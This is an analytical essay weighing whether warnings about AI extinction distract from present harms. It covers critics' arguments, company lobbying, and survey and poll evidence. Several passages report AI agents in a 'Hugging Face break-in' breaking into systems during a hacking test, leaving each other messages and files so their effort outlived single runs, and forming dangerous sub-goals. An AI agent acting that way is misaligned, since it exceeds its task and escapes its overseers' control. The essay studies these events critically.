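| Self-harm | Spot distress sooner, but also keep lonely users talking for longer |
| Local pollution | Do more with each unit of power, but attract more users |
| Cyberattacks | Help attackers, and also defenders who act quickly |

Total harm can rise even when accuracy improves. If the error rate of face recognition halves while police run three times as many searches, they will get one and a half times as many false matches.

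Cyberattacks are the hardest harm to classify as either present or future. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal with an AI agent is a victim today, but frontier developers are rapidly improving the ability used in the attack. Someone who cared only about present victims might therefore still want limits on the most capable models. Those limits would not help Lipps or the parents who lost their child benefit.

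### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case for dealing with AI's harms without restricting its development. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, rather than something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

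The prediction depends on how technologies spread. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages: building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because safety rules and caution hold back the riskiest uses. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies will have time to notice problems and fix them.

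They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, to "nonproliferation", which limits who can build or obtain powerful models. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defences outside the model, for example in the filters that scan incoming mail. They also want better reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They argue that nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies, and that its controls would probably fail once training became cheaper, leaving everyone else unprepared.

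Their later work builds on the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they wrote that readers who had come to agree with them after a disappointing GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. One product shouldn't change anyone's mind about where AI is going. In February 2026 they and several colleagues proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes. An agent that gets nine invoices in ten right still needs someone to check all ten if nobody can predict which one it will get wrong. That would slow its adoption, much as the essay predicts.

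*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. The forecasts that Benjamin Todd checked are better evidence, but they partly support the essay, because AI's abilities grew rapidly with little effect on GDP or employment, which is roughly what slow diffusion would look like.

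But slow diffusion, the essay's main check on AI, depends on users having reasons to be careful. A hospital tests a new system at length because a mistake could kill a patient. It is a weak check on criminals and AI companies. The criminal who attacked 17 organisations had no comparable reason to wait. AI companies can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as it runs, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this already matters.

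Resilience is good advice for nearly all present harms, and most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful even if they are wrong about superintelligence. But they acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging competition by releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who thinks such a system is very unlikely can reasonably accept that risk, but it is much too great for someone who expects one within ten years.

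## How could fear of future machines crowd out present harms?

Every hour that a legislature spends on superintelligence is an hour it can't spend on deepfakes or wrongful arrests. That is one example of the distraction argument, which usually has three steps:

1. People need something limited, such as news coverage or research money, to deal with present harms.
2. Talk of existential risk uses up some of it.
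3. Without that talk, much of what it used would have gone to present harms.

The third step is the hardest to defend, since a newspaper that drops a story about extinction might replace it with one about football.

Talk of extinction crowds out present harms if those harms would have received more attention without it. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month about present harms, up from 50 a year earlier. If they would have run 120 had nobody mentioned extinction, then talk of extinction has displaced 20 stories, even though coverage has doubled. If they would have run only 80, because talk of extinction got editors interested in AI, then it has added 20. Nobody can observe how many stories they would have run, so a rise or fall in coverage doesn't show whether present harms were crowded out.

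The crowding-out argument often comes with a moral complaint. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker's objection to waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged person in the world. She says this implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. She could be right about this even if talk of extinction took no attention away from present harms.

### How the argument has changed since 2016

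In an early version of this argument, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Kate Crawford studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo taught law at the University of Washington. They pointed out that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems, though researchers had no agreed way to measure the systems' lasting effects on people.

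Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) reprints a passage about a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. The program generally worked well, but it advised doctors to send people with asthma home, though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care, and the program, trained on those records, classed them as low-risk. Someone had to know the hospital's rules as well as the algorithm to see the mistake, which is a good reason to study how institutions use AI. But the example doesn't show that fear of future machines had kept anyone from doing so, and researchers did catch this error.

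By 2023 critics were also asking who benefited from fear of future machines. The letter calling for a six-month pause had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) criticized the letter and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said that the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had published it. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, according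 to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, an editorial in *Nature* that June also argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial added that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

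The argument resurfaced in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. Timnit Gebru told WIRED that all this talk was "meant to distract us". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was more cautious about motives. She argues that talk of extinction gives the executives a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever they believe.

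Gebru alleges a plan, which is much harder to prove than the effect Crawford and Calo alleged. Lennard's version doesn't require a plan, but it relies on timing, because she finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. A simpler explanation for the timing is that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come out in late August. The opposition she describes also grew during more than three years of headlines about extinction, so the headlines can't have distracted people very effectively.

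### Five ways it could happen

People who make the distraction argument have at least five different mechanisms in mind. One could be real even if the others aren't.

| Channel | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Public attention | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms, and the missing stories would have led someone to act |
| Lawmakers' time | Hours spent on future machines would otherwise have gone to bills on present harms, and some of those bills would have passed |
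| Money and talent | Donors and researchers who work on extinction would otherwise have worked on present harms |
| Expertise | People who warn of extinction take the place of people who understand present harms, and governments act differently as a result |
| Blame | People who hear that a machine "went rogue" hold its maker less responsible |

In a BBC article in May 2026, the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", said AI companies are telling people to "look over here" and to ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the passage. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes a similar complaint about AI weapons, which already kill people but are overlooked in debates about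 doomsday.

But stories about extinction can also prompt stories about present harms. Over nine days that September, Jacobin published two essays on whether to take extinction seriously, followed by the Sparrow interview and Branko Marcetic's essay on the damage AI is already doing. The last two begin with the debate about doomsday, so the editors apparently saw it as an occasion to cover something else. One left-wing magazine is not a representative sample, though, and survey experiments are a better way to test how warnings affect readers.

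Work on future AI risks could plausibly take lawmakers' time away from present harms, because every legislature has a limited calendar. But that time might instead come from an unrelated debate, such as one on farm subsidies, or legislators who learn about AI for one bill might find the next one easier to write.

Whether donations to AI safety research take money from work on present harms depends on what the donor would otherwise fund. Someone who gives because she fears extinction might otherwise give to pandemic prevention, in which case people like Angela Lipps lose nothing. But if a university with one vacancy for an AI researcher hires someone to study superintelligence instead of errors in face recognition, work on present harms loses out.

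Several critics argue that the wrong people get treated as experts. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that people who work in AI have mostly made wrong predictions and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. That is too harsh on their forecasts of the pace of progress, since company leaders did better than the public in Benjamin Todd's comparison.

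Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, is more careful in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because Coxon worked there for about three years. But some of Coxon's claims are speculation or outside his expertise, and Marcus complains that journalists rarely say which ones. Similarly, an AI engineer may know nothing about how police use a face-recognition match. A committee with room for only one witness would make a mistake by inviting that engineer to talk about policing, and it could make that mistake even if nobody mentioned extinction.

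### Can a bridge decide to collapse?

Unlike the other channels, shifting blame from builders to machines doesn't depend on a limited resource. In remarks to WIRED quoted by Moskovitz (2026), Gebru said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or why it decided to collapse. She had earlier argued to The Markup that companies describe their models in human terms to escape responsibility for making them safe.

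Gebru is right that "our model went rogue" sounds less damning than "we connected thousands of unreliable programs and failed to contain them". But people can describe what a machine did without excusing its maker. If a dog bites a postman, the owner may have to pay, even though everyone agrees that the dog bit him. Most accounts of the Hugging Face break-in describe what the agents wanted, yet OpenAI faces a class action over it.

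The bridge comparison also leaves out the investigation that follows a collapse. Engineers study how each part failed so that they can prevent another. For AI agents, this means reading their written reasoning to work out what they were trying to do, as METR did. Such a study can produce evidence against the company. METR found, for instance, that some agents had impossible tasks, which was OpenAI's mistake.

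Gebru also pointed out that people need permits to build a bridge. OpenAI needed none to run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. If her analogy holds, AI companies should need a licence, which is one of the limits that people worried about superintelligence want.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues have given the distraction argument its most careful academic treatment. They reconstruct it from newspaper articles and blog posts, without claiming that any one critic holds the whole of it. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

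- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals for new laws on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of future machines has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.

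For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the boom then made people worry.

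They accept that technology executives are prominent too, but say this is because the executives were already rich and powerful. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were academics and others with no obvious financial stake.

Some people doubt that companies use fear of future machines to draw attention away from present harms, or that this fear distracts politicians from them. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI that year of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about risks, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of danger. Governor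 Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They argue that the second premise also fails, because attention and money aren't always zero-sum. New investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm, and a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as talk of extinction spread. They concede that there could be some distraction and some real trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from a model's training data may help with discrimination but do nothing about extinction. Overall, they judge the claims behind the argument to be "largely unsupported".

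Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which would benefit if this argument failed. That doesn't make the replies wrong, but it is a good reason to check them, and several are weak.

Their explanation of the investment boom leaves out why OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was founded. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others said they started it in 2015 partly because they feared what AI might do. Without that fear, OpenAI might not exist, and someone else would have had to start the boom. It's hard to say how much this adds to present harms, since Google and others were also developing language models. But fear of AI and investment in it were connected years before ChatGPT.

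There is very little evidence for the reply about companies. Google apologized for its image generator in response to a scandal, so the apology doesn't show what the company prefers to discuss the rest of the time. The agreements at OpenAI are also weak evidence, because a company could silence its employees about specific dangers and still talk in public about distant ones.

The political examples have a different weakness. Newsom's deepfake laws show that California acted on present harms despite talk of extinction, but they don't show whether the state would have done more without that talk. The bill he vetoed had already taken up more than six months of the legislature's year.

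Swoboda and colleagues also tend to assume that if an effect has another cause, talk of extinction didn't contribute to it. Executives were powerful before anyone asked them about extinction, but being asked may have given them more power. The four effects also leave out two of the channels above, which are hype and investment, as distinct from research money and talent, and blame, which is central to Gebru's case.

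None of this is enough to establish the distraction argument. Anyone who makes a causal claim has to provide evidence for it, and the critics have mostly offered quotations from executives and suspicions about their motives. Swoboda and colleagues are also right about the second premise. Even if all four effects were real, critics would still have to show that these effects made people like Lipps worse off.

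### Do companies profit from frightening people?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to extinction warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A machine that could wipe out humanity must be very powerful, so warning about it also promotes it to investors as worth a fortune. Serazio (2026) makes much the same point in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

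Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger sincerely believe in the danger, but that they also use this belief to justify their industry's work, reasoning that if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will. Gebru told Duran about a similar "coded message", that the "good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine and anyone else will bring an apocalypse. She traces it back at least to 2015, when she asked Musk why he worried about AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change wouldn't kill every single human.

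The charge of hype depends on whether the danger is exaggerated. Seymour argues that it is, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his account, researchers see a regular pattern in what a model does, call it a goal for convenience, and then start treating it as a real cause that could produce further goals. He also says that a model doesn't persist over time, because it is a fixed function that runs only when someone uses it.

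The thermostat comparison is a fair warning about vocabulary, but it doesn't remove the danger. A chess program has no desires either, but a player who ignores its "plan" to take the queen will still lose the queen. The loss-of-control argument depends only on a system continuing to act towards some result when people try to stop it. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in also left each other messages and files, so their joint effort could persist beyond any single run.

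The evidence that warnings bring in money is mixed. AI companies grew enormously while their leaders talked about extinction, so the talk evidently hasn't driven investors or customers away. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but a few days of trading prove little, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares. Gebru told Duran that both companies had stepped up the rhetoric because they were preparing to sell shares, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. If selling shares and postponing the sale both count as proof of the same motive, it's hard to see what would count against it.

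Exaggeration can also hurt people directly. According to Jacobin, overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it was ready, and made people who don't understand it more likely to accept its mistakes. A detective who has read that AI will soon outthink humanity might well trust a face-recognition match too much. But this is mainly an objection to boasting about AI, since a warning that nobody can control it might just as easily make the detective more suspicious of it.

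### Two replies from the left

David Futrelle, who writes for The Nation, argues in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) that supporters of the marketing theory have never clearly explained how a man who criticises a company as he leaves it could be advertising for it. This is a good answer to anyone who called Coxon's resignation a publicity stunt. It works less well against Seymour, because a sincere warning can still help to sell a product.

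Futrelle also argues that people can take the break-in seriously without believing in a takeover, since criminals could use a similar swarm of agents to attack government websites or the controls of a water plant. He wants strict regulation either way.

In Jacobin, Leigh Phillips compares the warnings to the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which there really was a wolf. He writes that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, including a panic about tiny self-copying machines that would turn the world into "grey goo". But past false alarms are a reason to examine the evidence carefully, and saying that a warning may be hype is no substitute for that. Many of the people calling for precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system.

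Bailey's warning concerns banks, so it does little to support a prediction of extinction, but Phillips claims only that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit. A few days after his essay, a United Nations scientific panel published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control. Wright (2026) reports in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* that the panel, which doesn't sell AI models, treats the July break-in as evidence that agents can form dangerous sub-goals even when their task seems harmless.

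Suspicion about motives also applies to people who say that extinction is a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that AI's current problems deserved full attention, and he was sceptical of more futuristic predictions. Meta was building some of the most capable models in the world, so it had a clear interest in keeping regulators away from future ones. Newsom gave a similar argument as one of his reasons for vetoing a bill on the largest models, saying that it overlooked risks from smaller, specialised ones. His objection may have been sound, but here concern about other risks helped to defeat a limit on frontier AI, whereas people who call extinction a distraction expect fear of future machines to crowd out other risks.

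### What the companies lobbied for

Gebru takes the charge of self-interest further in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), published two days after the White House accord. She accuses executives of regulatory capture, saying they market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing law.

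Critics of Anthropic usually use the phrase for something else, strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Companies have in fact asked for different things:

| When | Who | What they sought or paid for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Relief from state AI bills, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
| June 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, reportedly | A ten-year ban on state regulation of AI |
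| June 2025 | Anthropic | Rejection of that ban |
| August 2025 | Investors Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others | A political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | A California law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $20 million for a group that supports AI regulation |
| September 2026 | Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | The voluntary accord |
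| November 2026 | Anthropic | A federal law with mandatory testing and power to block models |

OpenAI's record fits Gebru's description fairly well. Its chief executive signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and two years later the company offered to cooperate voluntarily in exchange for exemption from state rules. Futrelle reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed setting up an industry standards body, which might lead to more self-regulation. He found Dario Amodei's September proposals mostly voluntary as well.

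Anthropic fits it much less well. It probably warns about its own technology more than any other company, but it opposed the ban on state laws, and the federal law Amodei outlined in November would let outsiders stop its training runs. Anthropic might still gain if the requirements were too expensive for competitors. The California law makes that harder, because its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company the size of Pennine AI would be exempt from those duties.

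The proposed ban on state regulation was the biggest threat to people suffering present harms, since it could have blocked laws on biased hiring software as well as laws on frontier models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025. Its supporters mostly argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China, and didn't rely on fear of extinction. The *Nature* editorial would trace that argument to doomsday talk, because a government that thinks AI could decide the fate of the world will want to build it first. But a government can also want to beat China for money or military power alone.

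A bargain in Congress could prove the critics right. Legislators might pass a single national law on frontier models and, as part of the deal, cancel state laws on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. Companies would face fewer rules on the products they already sell, in exchange for strict rules on machines that don't exist yet.

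## Do extinction warnings make people care less about present harms?

The distraction argument is easiest to test on readers. If it is right, people who read that AI might wipe out humanity should then worry less about wrongful arrests or sexual deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't reliably make them less worried about present harms.

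### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, some people read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

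Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In February, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June, they asked all three questions.

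The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
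| | 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point while the rest stay where they were. That effect is modest, but readers saw only five headlines. Six of the seven differences for present harms are also positive. Most are too small to distinguish from chance, but they should be negative if the distraction argument is right.

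### Why adjust a p-value?

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines really had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. That threshold is reasonable for a single test, but someone who runs 20 independent tests of a treatment that does nothing has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the headlines had affected anyone, they could still have expected three or four significant results by chance.

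Adjusting a p-value raises it to account for the number of tests. In May, for example, the extinction headlines seemed to make people rate present harms 0.36 points more likely. The original p-value was 0.03, which would normally count as significant, but the adjusted one was 0.37.

### The result that looks like distraction

Also in May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. Critics would expect this, because a biased hiring program can seem trivial next to the end of the world. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049.

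The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and the rating rose by 0.11. The May result may have been chance, but the experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, and each person rated only one present harm, chosen at random. The June participants were all American and rated every harm on the list.

The headlines may still have affected this rating in June. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably slight.

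The article's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. Its text is more cautious, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The numbers do support Hoes's narrower claim, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

### Are people more worried about the present?

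Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. A forum post about the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objects that these ratings don't show which risk concerns people more. This is fair, because someone can worry a great deal about an unlikely disaster. The likelihood question also covered only ten years, so a participant who expected a catastrophe in 2040 should have given it a low rating.

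Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odder, since it's hard to see how biased decisions could matter as much as the end of humanity. Some people may have given a high number to anything that sounded bad.

The post calls the main finding "rather definitive" and unsurprising, because learning about one frightening feature of AI seldom makes another less frightening. It also quotes Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, who praised the study and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He also distinguished the individual opinions measured in the study from advocacy groups' influence on policy, which the study did not measure.

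### What five headlines can't show

"Rather definitive" is too strong. The participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas anyone who followed the news in September 2026 saw warnings about extinction for weeks. A small effect might build up with repetition, or people might get bored and stop noticing. The experiments also had no follow-up, so they can't show whether even the increased fear of catastrophe lasted.

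Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because people can rate every risk nine out of ten but can't spend the same evening campaigning against both deepfakes and superintelligence. A stricter test would be to give each participant £10 to divide between two charities and see whether extinction headlines changed the split. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and petition signatures, but their argument that extinction warnings don't distract from present harms is based on the ratings.

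The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced by gender and political views. Few, if any, would have been editors or committee chairs, whose attention matters far more. The experiments also took place in 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, when readers could dismiss a warning about uncontrollable AI as science fiction more easily than they can now.

### A doomsday packet

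Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest study since is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 815 Americans between January and May 2026. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's opinions of it. But it also gave 97 participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, including a warning that AI's abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

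Participants answered questions before and after reading, about topics including loss of control, the replacement of doctors and teachers, and AI's overall effect on society. The Doomsday packet changed their views substantially, so people's opinions of AI were still fairly easy to change in 2026. But this result can't show whether fear of extinction displaces other worries, because the articles covered major social harms as well as catastrophes.

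The human-sounding language had little or no immediate effect, even on whom people held responsible when AI caused harm. This is some evidence against Timnit Gebru's view that such language lets companies escape blame, although hearing it for years might have more effect than reading a few pages of it.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who went to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. The event took about an hour, and 89 of the roughly 180 people there completed surveys both before and after it.

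Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the shift look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the one centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. The mean rose only from about 51% to 57%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

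| How much people already knew about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(One person had heard nothing about it before.)

Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, or because they hadn't yet heard the best replies. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were just two people.

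The survey is weak evidence about the public. People who attend a talk on extinction are unusual, and even before this one began, their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The survey had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write up the results.

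The study provides even less evidence about distraction, because it had no questions about present harms. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. But the statement only makes AI risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so someone could strongly agree with it without caring any less about a neighbour who lost her benefits.

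### Do the two worries rise together?

Polls can show whether concern about present harms fell as fear of extinction grew, though they can't isolate the effect of warnings. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction strongly distracted people from present harms, liberals should now be less worried about those harms than they were in 2023. YouGov's comparison doesn't cover that, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that concern about AI in daily life and worry about job losses have both risen among Americans as a whole.

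Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough comparison of opinion before and after this autumn's warnings. On 30 September, after weeks of news about rogue agents, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 53%, little changed since March. So the warnings don't seem to have made people less worried about AI in daily life, though other news could have hidden a small effect.

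Poll results depend on how the questions are worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, which lowers the share who answer positively. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents. This doesn't show that people are more concerned about present harms than future ones, because the more popular answer would also cover a terrorist using AI to make a virus.

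Some people may worry more than others about danger in general. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29%. People who worried more about AI also thought dangers on their local roads, such as speeding and drunk driving, were more serious. There is little reason to expect fear of AI to distract people from speeding, and this pattern gives no sign that it does. But comparing anxious people with calm people can't show whether reading a new warning about AI changes how much someone cares about other dangers.

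Experts' concerns also seem spread across several kinds of danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Disinformation, which is already a problem, got 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

### Which warnings make people want to act?

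Campaigners against extinction may have a different problem, that their message doesn't move many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, it came only fourth.

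Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One clumsy message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and better wording might have raised the score for extinction. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than signing a petition or phoning a senator. Because the method forces people to choose between messages, it can't show whether worrying about extinction makes anyone worry less about jobs.

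Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through more than two years of prominent extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025 with the news about suicides linked to chatbots. So the warnings evidently hadn't left people too distracted to notice a present harm.

The researchers want strong action on catastrophic risks, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They hope public anger will produce rules that also reduce the larger dangers. If campaigners took this advice, people who fear extinction would be paying to publicise present harms. The plan could backfire, because voters who got better protection for children might think the problem with AI was solved. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that the Zurich result doesn't rule out the possibility that present harms distract people from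 catastrophic risks. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help test this, since some of their participants read only about present harms and then rated the risk of catastrophe.

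## Have future risks displaced laws, funding or news coverage?

Extinction headlines didn't reliably make readers care less about present harms, but fear of extinction could still lead editors, legislators and funders to neglect those harms, and they decide which harms people investigate, ban or study. So far, newspapers, laws and budgets show only weak signs of this. Work on present harms has suffered some losses since the start of 2025, but other political aims explain most of them better than fear of extinction does.

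### What the news covered

The largest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o found mentions of harmful effects in 16,312 of them.

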